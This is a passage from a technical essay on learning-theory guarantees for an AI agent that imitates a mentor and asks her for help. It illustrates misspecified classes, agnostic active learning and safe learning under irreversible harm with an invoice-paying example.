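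Grünwald and Langford adjust the construction to bring the Bayesian error rate arbitrarily close to 36% when the best classifier's is 20%, which is the largest gap their theorem allows. They also prove an upper limit on the average error rate, but when the best classifier's error rate is 20%, that limit is 72%, which is worse than guessing. The data contain enough information to find the good classifier, since a simpler learning rule that minimises an upper bound on the error rate gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate in the same class.

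A committee could do much better here than a single Bayesian prediction. Suppose an agent learned from a long record of the mentor's decisions and formed a committee of five lucky classifiers. On easy examples, all five would be right. On hard ones, each would be right half the time, independently of the others, so all five would be wrong on about one hard example in 32. The agent would make silent errors on about 2% of new examples, compared with 20% if it relied on the best classifier alone. But it would have to ask the mentor about roughly 66% of new examples, and questions would never become rare as long as the posterior kept favouring lucky classifiers. The committee helps because the posterior, though wrong, spreads its weight over hypotheses that disagree, and the disagreement trigger can detect that.

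Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar problem in ordinary linear regression. In their main experiment, an outcome depended on four variables, and the learner averaged over models with up to 50 variables. Half of the data points were exactly zero in every variable and in the outcome, so they had no noise, while the rest had considerable noise. The models' only false assumption was that the amount of noise was the same everywhere, since the class contained the correct formula for predicting the outcome.

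Up to about 100 data points, the Bayesian model's expected squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class. It favoured models with too many variables and underestimated its errors. When the noise was the same everywhere, as the model assumed, the method did very well, and raising the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. With the misspecified noise, the same change delayed the recovery. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the set-up to cause problems and don't know how often real data behave this way.

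They explain the result by the difference between a mixture and its members. In the coin example, equal weights on 0.2 and 0.8 give an average prediction of 0.5, which is exactly right although neither hypothesis is. In the regression, a mixture of overcomplicated models predicted the noiseless points with great confidence, and the resulting gain in logarithmic score outweighed its worse predictions elsewhere. After about 90 data points, the mixture led the best single model by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the Bayesian model's own assumptions. Bayes' rule updates weights only according to the logarithmic score, so it did not move weight to the model that best predicted the outcome itself.

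### Convex classes

This can happen only if some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Every mixture is then itself a hypothesis in the class, so none can be closer to the truth than the nearest hypothesis. The supermartingale argument behind Theorem 2 therefore works for the nearest hypothesis in a convex class, even though that hypothesis doesn't match the mentor.

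To see why, let h* be the nearest hypothesis and h any other. Mix a small share λ of h into h*. The mixture belongs to the class, so its divergence from the mentor can't be smaller than that of h*. For very small λ, the divergence changes by

λ · (1 − sum of m(a) · h(a)/h*(a))

Since this can't be negative, the sum is at most 1. The same holds if the class's average prediction ξ replaces h. Now let z be 1 divided by the current weight of h*, as in the proof of Theorem 2. After a question,

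expected new z = z · (sum of m(a) · ξ(a)/h*(a)) ≤ z

So h* stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

This works even if the class isn't convex, provided no mixture of its members is nearer to the mentor than h*. In the two-coin example, if the mentor chooses heads with probability 0.9, the nearest hypothesis is the one at 0.8. Comparing it with the one at 0.2 gives a sum of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625, so the bound holds. If she chooses heads with probability 0.6, the sum is 1.75 and the bound fails, because a mixture of the two hypotheses can predict exactly 0.6.

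Keeping the nearest hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the imitator is safe. When the mentor lies between the two coins, both coins together keep the imitator's probabilities below hers, but one of them will eventually drop out. When she lies beyond 0.8, the bound protects the nearest hypothesis, but both hypotheses give tails too much probability. With these two coins, the imitator gets both protections only if the mentor matches one of them exactly.

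Adding every mixture of the coins would fill the gap between them, so the class would contain the mentor at 0.5 or 0.6. This is rarely practical for richer models. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that ordinary regression would need a class in which the noise could follow any mixture of any number of bell curves. Top sets add a difficulty of their own, because each member needs a positive prior weight. A convex class with at least two different members contains a continuum of hypotheses, most of which must have zero weight. In practice, the designer would have to use a finite grid of mixtures, which would usually contain only a near match to the mentor.

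The inequality must also hold for the questions the imitator asks. A hypothesis may be nearest to the owner on average over all her invoices but far from her on the few invoices where the committee disagrees. Since the imitator learns mainly from those, it may discard the hypothesis that is best overall. This problem doesn't arise if the same hypothesis is nearest in every kind of situation.

### Tempered and bagged posteriors

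Another way to protect the nearest hypothesis is to learn more slowly. A tempered posterior takes the probability each hypothesis gave to the answers, raises it to a power η (the learning rate), and multiplies the result by the prior weight. This is the ordinary posterior when η is 1, and the weights never change when η is 0. For the two coins, the odds become 4 to the power η · (heads − tails), so at η = 0.4 the difference must reach 25 instead of 10 before one hypothesis drops out. With a fair coin, this takes 625 questions on average instead of 100.

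Tempering can also restore the supermartingale bound in a class that isn't convex. The nearest hypothesis h* has the protection of Theorem 2 if, for every other hypothesis h,

sum of m(a) · (h(a)/h*(a))^η ≤ 1

For a mentor at 0.6, this holds if η is at most about 0.29. With the ordinary posterior and α at 10⁻⁶, there is a 1.7% chance that the imitator drops the 0.8 hypothesis and keeps the worse one. At η = 0.29, the bound limits this chance to at most two in a million. The closer the two hypotheses are to a tie, the smaller η has to be. For a mentor at 0.55, η must be below about 0.145, and for a fair coin no positive value works.

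The designer doesn't know the mentor's probabilities, so she can't calculate η from this condition. SafeBayes, the method Grünwald and van Ommen tested, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and predicts each one with a hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total expected loss. Because each prediction comes from a single hypothesis, the loss is high when the hypotheses predict badly individually, even if their mixture predicts well.

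In most runs of the misspecified regression, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as in the correctly specified experiment, roughly as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than the ordinary posterior in the main experiment.

Bagging is another way to prevent overconfidence. The learner resamples its data many times with replacement, calculates an ordinary posterior for each resample, and averages the posteriors. If an imitator has seen 55 heads and 45 tails, the ordinary posterior gives the 0.2 hypothesis a weight of just under one in a million. The bagged posterior gives it about 16%, because roughly one resample in seven has more tails than heads, which favors the 0.2 hypothesis, and about one in 20 has equal numbers, which gives the two hypotheses equal weight.

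The table shows roughly how many questions the imitator asks on average before one of the two hypotheses leaves the top set, with α = 10⁻⁶. The first two columns of results follow from the random walk, and the entries for bagging are rough estimates.

| Mentor's probability of heads | Ordinary posterior | Tempered, η = 0.4 | Bagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 625 | Practically never |
| 0.6 | 48 | 125 | Several hundred |
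| 0.8 | 17 | 42 | A few dozen |

With a fair coin, bagging nearly always keeps both hypotheses, unless the first ten answers are identical, which has a probability of 1 in 512. When both remain, the imitator behaves like one with a fixed committee: it asks about 60% of the time and stays safe. With a mentor at 0.6, all three methods eventually lose the 0.2 hypothesis, and from then on the imitator chooses heads 80% of the time and never asks. Tempering and bagging lengthen the period in which the committee protects the mentor, but they also make the imitator ask more questions when one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

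Statisticians haven't settled on a way to choose the learning rate η. Wu and Martin compared four methods, including SafeBayes, by how often their credible sets contained the best-fitting parameter. All four did well in some examples, but the misspecification in others was too severe for any of them. The most reliable method used resampled data to adjust η until the sets reached their stated coverage. Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

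Jewson also reviews methods that replace the logarithmic score with another loss, so that outlying observations have less influence. These change which hypothesis counts as nearest, but the posterior still settles on one from the same class. The review also mentions recent predictive extensions of Bayesian updating, without assessing them. An update that scored the weighted average of the two coins, rather than each coin separately, would favour roughly equal weights if the mentor were a fair coin, and weights of about two thirds and one third if the mentor were at 0.6. Both coins would stay on the committee in either case, so the imitator would again be safe but would never stop asking the mentor.

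All these methods adjust the weights of hypotheses already in the class. In the earlier example, all three hypotheses put the probability of payment at 0.90 or more for invoices that the owner always holds, so the imitator would pay at least nine out of ten of them whatever the weights.

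## Guarantees measured against the best hypothesis in the class

Suppose the owner of the small firm decides about each new invoice by tossing a fair coin. An agent that acts without asking is then wrong half the time, whatever its hypotheses and however it weights them, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. If it handles T invoices and asks about Q of them, then on average

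silent errors = (T − Q)/2

With 10,000 invoices and 400 questions, the agent makes about 4,800 silent errors. To cut the errors to 100, it would have to ask about 9,800 of the invoices. No rule for asking can keep both questions and silent errors rare for every possible mentor.

This also holds when the mentor isn't random. The owner could toss all the coins in advance and list the results, which would give her a fixed policy with no pattern. For any agent, the number of questions plus twice the number of silent errors averages T over all such lists, so it is at least T on some list. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result is harder to prove because they also assume that similar situations are about equally safe.

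Without some assumption about the mentor, a guarantee has to be weaker. An agnostic guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class. This is easy to meet if the mentor decides by tossing a coin, because the agent and every hypothesis will be wrong about half the time. The guarantee's value depends on how good the best hypothesis is and on what "nearly as well" means.

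### Counting the mentor's exceptions

The mildest departure from realizability is a mentor who follows some hypothesis except on a limited number of inputs. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, study this case for yes-or-no answers and at most ℓ exceptions. They prove that for some finite classes, any learner that asks finitely many questions makes at least ℓ mistakes in the worst case.

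A class with one hypothesis shows why. Suppose the hypothesis is that the owner pays every invoice, and she has ℓ exceptions. At some point the agent stops asking. After that, each new invoice it pays may be one of her exceptions, until she has none left, and each one it holds may be one she would have paid. For some infinite classes the minimum is higher, at ℓ + d, where d is the class's Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence can force on a learner that never asks, even when the class contains the truth.

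To get a positive result, Zhang and Chaudhuri enlarge the class so that it contains every original hypothesis combined with every possible set of up to ℓ exceptions. The enlarged class contains the mentor, so a learner for the realizable case can run on it. But this class is hard to learn without mistakes. With one original hypothesis, 400 possible invoices and at most one exception, it has 401 members. To avoid every mistake, an agent would have to ask about all 400 invoices, as it did with the 400 suppliers.

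Permitting a few mistakes can save many questions. Zhang and Chaudhuri credit Sayedi and colleagues with showing that if a finite class H contains the truth and the learner may make k mistakes, it needs only about

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1))

questions. For 1,000 hypotheses, the number falls from 999 with no mistakes to about 63 with one and 30 with two. But in this model the learner finds out the right answer after every prediction, so each mistake also teaches it something. An agent that pays an invoice without asking gets no such correction unless the owner happens to check. It can repeat a single mistake indefinitely.

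The limit of ℓ exceptions also fits some mentors badly. If the firm receives an invoice with a changed account number every month, the number of exceptions grows for as long as the agent runs.

### Agnostic KWIK

If the mentor's answers are numbers, a hypothesis can be slightly wrong everywhere instead of completely wrong in a few places. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend the "knows what it knows" framework to this case by allowing a nonzero approximation error. They find that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

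A simplified version of the problem shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. In this version, the agent estimates how much of each invoice the owner would set aside for tax, and one of its hypotheses is always within D euros of her answer. The agent knows D and keeps every hypothesis that has been within D of all her answers so far. If the remaining hypotheses' predictions for a new invoice span at most 2D, the agent uses their midpoint, and otherwise it asks the owner.

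The best member always stays on this committee. When the agent doesn't ask, its estimate is the midpoint of the predictions, which is within D of the best member's prediction. That prediction is within D of the owner's answer, so the estimate is off by at most 2D. When the agent asks, the predictions span more than 2D, so no answer can be within D of all of them, and at least one hypothesis is removed. With ten hypotheses, the agent therefore asks at most nine questions. The enumeration algorithm had the same limit on questions, but its predictions were exact.

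An agent that guarantees an error below 2D may have to ask forever. Take D = 5 and only two hypotheses, which predict 95 and 105 euros for every invoice. If the owner keeps answering 100, both predictions are within 5 euros of her answers, so the agent can't rule out either hypothesis. Her next answer could still be as low as 90 if the first hypothesis is the good one, or as high as 110 if the second is. The best estimate is 100, which could be off by 10 euros. To guarantee an error of at most 9 euros, the agent would have to ask about every invoice.

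Linear predictions illustrate how large the slowdown can be. Suppose the mentor's answer is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, each coded as +1 or −1. If the class contains the exact weights and there is no noise, a KWIK learner needs at most 1,000 answers, because it can work out the answer for any input that is a linear combination of earlier ones. Now suppose the mentor's answers are only within D of some weighted sum. We can choose more than 10²⁷ inputs so that any two have the same values for between 25% and 75% of their features. For each input on this list, some weighted sum predicts 2D there and between −D and D on all the others, and flipping the signs of its weights gives a sum that predicts −2D there. If the mentor answers 0 to every question, the sums for inputs that haven't yet arrived all remain possible, so her answer to the next input could be anything from −3D to 3D. A learner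 that guarantees an error below 3D would therefore have to ask about every input on the list.

The slowdown depends on how the required accuracy compares with D. If the designer can tolerate errors of 100D, this construction is no obstacle. Misspecification causes a large slowdown when she wants predictions not much worse than the best member's.

The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* applies KWIK to a human's answers and notes that it is hard to prove anything for classes more complicated than a small set of experts or linear predictors. Even linear predictors can be hard to learn when they are only approximately right.

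Researchers mostly use KWIK learners in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and treats the parts the learner doesn't know as worth exploring. Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic model learner still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, so an approximately correct model can be enough.

A guarantee measured against the best hypothesis isn't enough for an absolute prohibition. If yes-or-no answers are coded as 0 or 1, a wrong answer is off by 1. A class without an exact hypothesis therefore has D = 1, and an allowance of 2D permits any answer. If the hypotheses predict probabilities, D can be small, but the guarantee has the same weakness as an additive match.

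### Dropping hypotheses only on statistical evidence

Most learning theory requires only good average accuracy on inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Misspecification does much less damage under that standard. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett show that, in many settings, a class that is learnable when it contains the truth is also learnable agnostically. KWIK's standard is stricter and doesn't average errors over inputs, so even a few exceptions matter.

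Agnostic learning still takes more data. Lecture notes from UMass prove that

2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε²

random answers are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error rate is within ε of the best member's. For the ten spending limits, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%, this comes to about 120,000 answers. If the class contained the truth, the corresponding standard bound, ln(|H|/δ)/ε, would require about 530.

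In this procedure, the mentor answers every time. An active learner saves the mentor work by asking only where hypotheses disagree. But it can't use the enumeration algorithm's rule for eliminating hypotheses, because a single true answer may eliminate the best hypothesis in the class, as the owner's payment of the 900-euro rent did.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford's algorithm A² (for "agnostic active") draws inputs at random and asks about those on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. It uses the answers to calculate upper and lower bounds on each hypothesis's error rate, and it drops a hypothesis only when its lower bound is above another's upper bound. The rent then counts as a single error against the best spending limit. Suppose the owner has answered 100 questions on which two spending limits differed. By a standard bound, to drop one of them with at most a 0.5% risk of dropping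 the better one, the agent needs it to have been wrong at least 67 times.

A later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, explained in the University of Washington's *Lecture 14*, compares the best-fitting hypothesis that predicts "pay" for each new input with the best-fitting one that predicts "hold". If the two fit earlier answers about equally well, the algorithm queries the owner. If one fits much worse, the algorithm adopts the other's prediction without a query and adds it to its records. When all the good limits would pay the fraudster, the algorithm therefore records "pay" as though the owner had said it. This doesn't distort the comparison between those limits, since they all match the false entry, but the records now misrepresent what the owner would have said.

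The number of questions depends on two quantities. One is η, the error rate of the best member. The other is the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures how widely hypotheses close to the best member can scatter their differences from it. Take all hypotheses that differ from the best member on at most a share r of inputs, and find the share of inputs on which at least one of them differs from it. Then

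θ = the largest value, over all r, of that second share divided by r

If invoice amounts are spread evenly and every spending limit is allowed, the limits that differ from the best one on at most a share r of invoices lie just above and just below it. Together they differ from it on a share 2r of invoices, so θ is 2. With the 400 suppliers, each hypothesis that she distrusts one particular supplier differs from "she trusts everyone" on one invoice in 400, but together these hypotheses differ from it on every invoice, so θ is 400.

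After enough answers, every hypothesis left on the committee has an error rate close to η. Wherever two of them differ, one is wrong, so any two differ on at most about 2η of inputs. By the definition of θ, the committee as a whole disagrees on at most about

2θη

of inputs, which is the share the agent still has to ask about. If the best limit is wrong about 1% of invoices, the agent asks about no more than 4%. This share may never fall to zero. If one member is clearly better than all the others, the committee eventually narrows to it and the questions stop, but if several are nearly tied, the agent can go on asking for a very long time.

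To get within ε of the best member's error rate, these algorithms need at most about θη²/ε² answers once ε is well below η, apart from factors for the size of the class and some logarithms. In the worst case, any active learner needs at least about η²/ε² answers, because the hypotheses may differ only where the owner's answers look like coin tosses. Finding the better hypothesis then means detecting a bias of about ε/η, and detecting a bias of b takes about 1/b² tosses. If the best member is wrong 10% of the time and the agent wants to come within 0.1 percentage points of that rate, this is about 10,000 answers. If the best member is perfect, the η²/ε² term is zero, and for spending limits the number of answers grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

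*Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) lets the learner show the mentor a set of cases and ask her to point out one with a given answer. The owner could look through a pile of invoices for one that she would hold, which might reveal the changed account number. Such questions reduce the number of queries needed, but by much less in the agnostic case than under realizability.

Protecting against misspecification can require more questions when the class does contain the truth. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) shows that on some such problems, every agnostic active classification algorithm has worse worst-case performance than the best algorithm that relies on realizability. A designer who suspects that her class is nearly adequate has to decide whether the protection is worth the additional questions.

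*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes version spaces as brittle and avoids them by never eliminating a hypothesis. Its algorithm asks about each input with a probability that shrinks as the best hypothesis that disagrees with the leading one on that input falls further behind. It weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of requesting it, so an answer requested with a probability of one in 20 counts as 20 answers. Such an agent can still detect an error shared by a committee of the leading hypotheses, because it occasionally asks about inputs where a weaker hypothesis disagrees with them. It would never ask about a changed account number on an invoice for 50 euros, because every limit in the class would allow the payment.

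Recent work has focused on making agnostic methods computationally practical. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an active learner that can abstain and whose hypotheses predict the probability of each answer. The learner doesn't need to be given κ, the amount by which its class misses the true probabilities. But its guarantee holds only if κ is at most the target accuracy ε, so the class must already contain a hypothesis about as accurate as the designer wants the result to be. An earlier algorithm by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy has no such condition but is computationally inefficient.

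### Acting only as the best member would

An active learner must deliver one good hypothesis at the end, but an agent with a mentor acts throughout, so each action it takes without asking matters. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) give a guarantee that covers each answer in selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer. Under this guarantee, which they call pointwise competitiveness, any answer the classifier gives must match that of the best predictor in the class.

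They achieve this with high probability using what they call the low error selective strategy. The learner finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a random sample of the mentor's answers. It then forms a committee of every hypothesis whose error rate on the sample is within a certain margin of that one's, and answers only where the whole committee agrees. The margin must be wide enough to keep the best hypothesis in the class on the committee despite sampling error. With ten hypotheses and 10,000 answers, a standard calculation gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points for 95% confidence.

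The enumeration algorithm's safety proof still works if the best hypothesis in the class replaces the true one. The best hypothesis is on the committee, so any unanimous prediction is also the best hypothesis's prediction. The proof no longer needs realizability, but its conclusion is now about the best hypothesis rather than the mentor.

For the owner, this means silent errors occur on at most a share η of all invoices. If the best limit misjudges 1% of invoices and the agent acts alone on half of all invoices, up to 2% of the actions it takes alone may be wrong. The agent may well do better than the best member, because the owner decides every case where the committee disagrees, and those cases will include some of the best member's errors.

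Once the best member is on the committee, the agent matches it on every later invoice it handles alone, whatever the invoice's source. But "best" is defined by the source the sample came from. If fraudsters start sending invoices unlike any in the firm's records, the agent will still copy the limit that did best on the old invoices, and that limit may be wrong about nearly all the new ones.

### Imitation over many steps

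An agent's actions can change the distribution of inputs it later receives. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a helicopter. A model learned from an expert's flights is accurate near the expert's path, but a controller built on it may fly into regions where the model is inaccurate.

Copying a mentor's recorded actions carries the same risk. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of error at each step in situations the mentor would reach, but gets every step wrong after its first error. Over 100 steps, it makes about 37 errors on average, compared with one if it could recover after each error.

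In DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the imitator acts, and the mentor then supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reached. The imitator adds her answers to its data, retrains and acts again. The retraining can use any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose total loss exceeds that of the best fixed hypothesis in the class by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. On average, the successive imitators therefore do nearly as well as that hypothesis would have done in the situations they reached, even if the class does not contain the mentor. But in basic DAgger the imitator asks about every situation it visits, so a designer who wants questions to become rare must add a rule for asking less.

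Ross and Bagnell adapt the idea to learning a model of the world. For a simple method that collects data once, fits a model and then plans with it, they prove that

extra cost ≤ c · R · ε · γ/(1 − γ)²

apart from any shortfall in the planning itself. Here ε is the model's average error in predicting the next state, R is the range of possible costs in a single step, and γ determines how much later costs count. The coverage factor c grows when the agent visits situations that were rare in its training data. With unlimited data, ε falls to the error of the best model in the class, and no further.

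At γ = 0.99, the multiplier on c · R · ε is 9,900, while the total cost can vary by only 100R. Even with c = 1, the bound is uninformative unless the average prediction error is below about 1%, and with c = 10 the error has to be below 0.1%. Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the extra cost equals the bound, so a better proof would not give a smaller bound in general. Like DAgger, their main method repeatedly collects new data by acting on the current model. It mixes this with data from a separate exploration policy. If the exploration covers the right situations, for example because it comes from expert demonstrations, the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of possible states grows.

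*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers a learner that must find a nearly optimal policy from a given class and can consult an expert. If the expert's own policy is in the class, the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but if it isn't, the learner may need a number of queries proportional to the class's spanning capacity. This is the largest number of different situation–action pairs that the policies can together reach at any one step in an environment without randomness. For the class of all fixed 20-step plans with two actions per step, the spanning capacity is 2²⁰, or about a million, and each further step doubles it.

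A mentor whose policy is outside the class can give excellent advice that doesn't help in choosing a policy within it. If the owner would phone the supplier about every doubtful invoice, and no policy in the class can use a phone, her answers don't show which of those policies is best. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* calls it unreasonable to assume that human annotators' policy belongs to a class of neural networks, and leaves open which further assumptions would make their advice useful again.

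The doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defends the agnostic aim on the practical grounds that realizability is hard to verify and that a good policy may be simple even when the world is too complex to model accurately. For example, a sound rule for paying invoices may be much shorter than an accurate model of every supplier and fraudster.

### When the best member pays the fraudster

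Suppose the best spending limit is wrong only about fraudulent invoices with changed account numbers, which make up one invoice in 10,000 and are always below the limit. In a firm that handles 1,000 invoices a month, an agent that matches this limit fully satisfies the agnostic guarantee but still pays a fraudster about once every ten months.

Adding a hypothesis that contains the right rule doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the owner pays every invoice below 700 euros unless the account number has changed, and the class contains two hypotheses. The lax one is that she pays everything below 700 euros, and the strict one is that she pays everything below 690 euros unless the account number has changed. If one invoice in 1,000 falls between 690 and 700 euros, the strict hypothesis makes about ten times as many errors as the lax one. The lax hypothesis is then the best in the class, even though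 the strict one errs only by holding a few invoices that the owner would have paid.

While both hypotheses are on the committee, they disagree about every changed account number below 690 euros, so the agent asks and the owner is safe. At a 0.5% risk of dropping the better hypothesis, the agent drops the strict one after about 16 answers on which the two differ, which typically takes around 14,000 invoices. After that, the agent pays the fraudsters, even though it has improved by the agnostic standard.

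The designer can avoid this by weighting errors by their cost. If a payment to a fraudster counts for more than about ten wrongly held invoices, the strict hypothesis becomes the best member of the class. But she must know in advance which errors are disastrous, and the learner needs enough data to estimate their cost. If the worst error costs 10,000 euros and the agent should come within one euro per invoice of the best member, the bound from UMass rises to about 1.2 billion answers. A sharper analysis would lower this number, but no learner can estimate from data the cost of a kind of fraud that does not appear in its data.

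A better learning method can't generally remove the contribution of the class's own error either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves this for reward learning with a worst-case lower bound that applies to any learner, including one whose output lies outside the class. The bound measures the class's error by its average square, which gives little information about the largest errors. An average squared error of 0.01 may come from an error of 0.1 on every input, or from an error of 1 on 1% of inputs and none on the rest. A system trained to seek high rewards may end up encountering mostly inputs from that 1%.

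*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020) considers an agent with a simulator that is exactly right except for one action in one state. If the agent doesn't know where the error is, it can't always use the simulator to significantly reduce the real experience it needs to learn a near-optimal policy.

The relative guarantee is enough when every possible error is affordable. If no error costs more than M, the best member's errors cost at most ηM per decision on average. If a limit is wrong on 1% of invoices and the worst consequence is a late fee of 20 euros, the bound is 20 cents per invoice, probably less than the cost of the owner's time. If the worst consequence is a loss of 50,000 euros, the bound is 500 euros per invoice. The calculation also assumes that costs add up, so it fails if one error can bankrupt the firm or set off a series of others. Cohen and colleagues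 want safety however bad the event is, so there is no M, and a guarantee about average error can't provide that safety.

A designer can limit the damage by including policies that ask the mentor in the comparison class. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a loss to abstentions as well as errors, and describes KWIK as essentially the case where an error has infinite loss and an abstention has none. Suppose a question costs the invoice agent's owner one euro and an error costs ten. If the owner decides by coin toss, always asking costs one euro per invoice, while acting alone costs five on average. An agent that does nearly as well as the best policy in such a class never costs much more than asking about every invoice would. With a coin-tossing owner, it would rightly keep asking. To learn that asking is better, it must sometimes ask about invoices it would otherwise have handled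 alone, because it doesn't see the errors it makes when it doesn't ask. If an error has infinite loss, a policy that errs even once has infinite total loss, so a guarantee of doing nearly as well as that policy doesn't limit the agent's loss.

Pointwise competitiveness can protect the mentor even from unlimited losses if the best hypothesis in the class never makes the fatal error. A guarantee of coming within ε of that hypothesis's error rate is weaker here, because the agent may still differ from it on a few inputs, possibly including the fatal ones.

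This suggests using hypotheses that are reliable about a few important matters and leave the rest unspecified. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a model assigns each action a set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single one. Such a model constrains what may happen, and it can be much easier to specify and learn than a full model of a complicated environment. For example, a constraint could be that the owner never pays into a changed account, without specifying her spending limit or her moods. The agent would still need at least one constraint in its class to be true and strong enough to rule out the disaster.

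## Assumptions that can take the place of realizability

Any guarantee needs an assumption that extends the mentor's answers to situations where the agent never asked her. Researchers have studied two alternatives to realizability. One is that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The other is that some hypothesis correctly describes part of her behaviour and leaves the rest unspecified.

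### Copying the mentor's answer to a similar case

Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that must avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let π(x) be the action the mentor would take there. The agent never observes μ. It learns only from the mentor's actions when it asks. Local generalization is the assumption that some number L satisfies

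|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

for all situations x and x′. If the mentor showed that an action was safe in x′, it is therefore probably safe in a similar situation x. She doesn't have to act the same way in both. The owner may pay an invoice for 699 euros and hold one for 701, as long as paying the second would do little harm.

With this assumption alone, the agent can use a simple rule that needs no hypotheses. For each new invoice, it finds the closest one that it has asked the owner about. If the distance between the two is at most ε, it copies her answer, and otherwise it asks. Suppose invoices differ only in their amount, on a scale where 1 is 1,000 euros, and L is 1. With ε at 0.001, or one euro, the agent asks at most 1,000 questions, and each copied answer adds at most 0.001 to the probability of catastrophe.

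That may be good enough if the worst outcome is a late fee. But over a million invoices, the added risks could sum to 1,000, so the rule gives no guarantee against even one catastrophe. To limit the sum to 0.1, ε would have to be 10⁻⁷, which could take more questions than there are invoices.

The impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues shows that a cleverer rule can't fix this without a further assumption. Their proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small one, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million invoices with amounts spread evenly, and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. With L at 1, a wrong action there carries an average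 risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of handling all million invoices safely is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly do so.

### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class Π that a learner could learn if catastrophe were impossible. Π can meet this condition either by having a finite Littlestone dimension, or by having a finite VC dimension when the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the policies in Π can produce every possible combination of two actions. The limit on concentration is that no group of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution.

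Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general version of the algorithm. At each step it works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm for Π proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the closest earlier situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor took the proposed action. If none is within ε, it asks her again and does what she does.
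3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random with a small fixed probability and uses those answers to improve later proposals. Its questions don't depend on disagreement, because it asks when it has no similar case in which the owner paid, even if every policy in Π predicts that she would pay. The enumeration algorithm would never ask about such a case.

The safety proof combines the two assumptions. Local generalization limits the added risk of each mistake to Lε, and the class limits the number of mistakes. If Π has Littlestone dimension d and the agent asks k random questions on average, it makes at most about dT/k mistakes in T decisions. A class of ten spending limits has d = 3. For a million invoices that differ only in amount, the theorem sets k at about 31,600 and ε at 0.001. The agent then makes at most about 95 mistakes, which add less than 0.1 to the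 total risk when L is 1. It asks for help on roughly 3% of the invoices.

In general, if n numbers describe each situation, the total added risk and the number of questions grow or shrink at the following rates, apart from constants and logarithms:

| Version | Total added risk | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| 2025 | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

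The total risk and the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero as the planned number of decisions grows, but very slowly when n is large. Under the 2025 bound, halving that share takes 16 times as many decisions when one number describes each situation (n = 1) and about four million times as many when ten do (n = 10).

Neither assumption is enough by itself. The 2024 paper also proves that avoiding catastrophe can be impossible without local generalization, even when Π has finite VC dimension and the situations are well spread out.

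The 2025 paper still explicitly assumes realizability, since Π must contain the mentor's policy. Learning algorithms that don't need this assumption have error bounds that grow roughly as √T, which is too fast for the paper's main result. Suppose the best policy in Π differs from the owner's on 1% of the million invoices. The agent could then make 10,000 mistakes instead of 95, and the bound on its total added risk would rise from less than 0.1 to 10, which guarantees nothing. Each mistake would still add at most 0.001 to the risk, whereas a silent error by the enumeration algorithm can do arbitrarily large harm.

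Π can be very broad, which makes realizability easier to accept. For example, it could contain every rule that switches between paying and holding at most 20 times as the amount rises. This class is infinite, but its VC dimension is only 21, and it would contain the policy of almost any owner who decides by amount. It wouldn't cover an owner whose decisions vary with mood, because each policy in Π always gives the same answer in the same situation.

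### Actions that can't be undone

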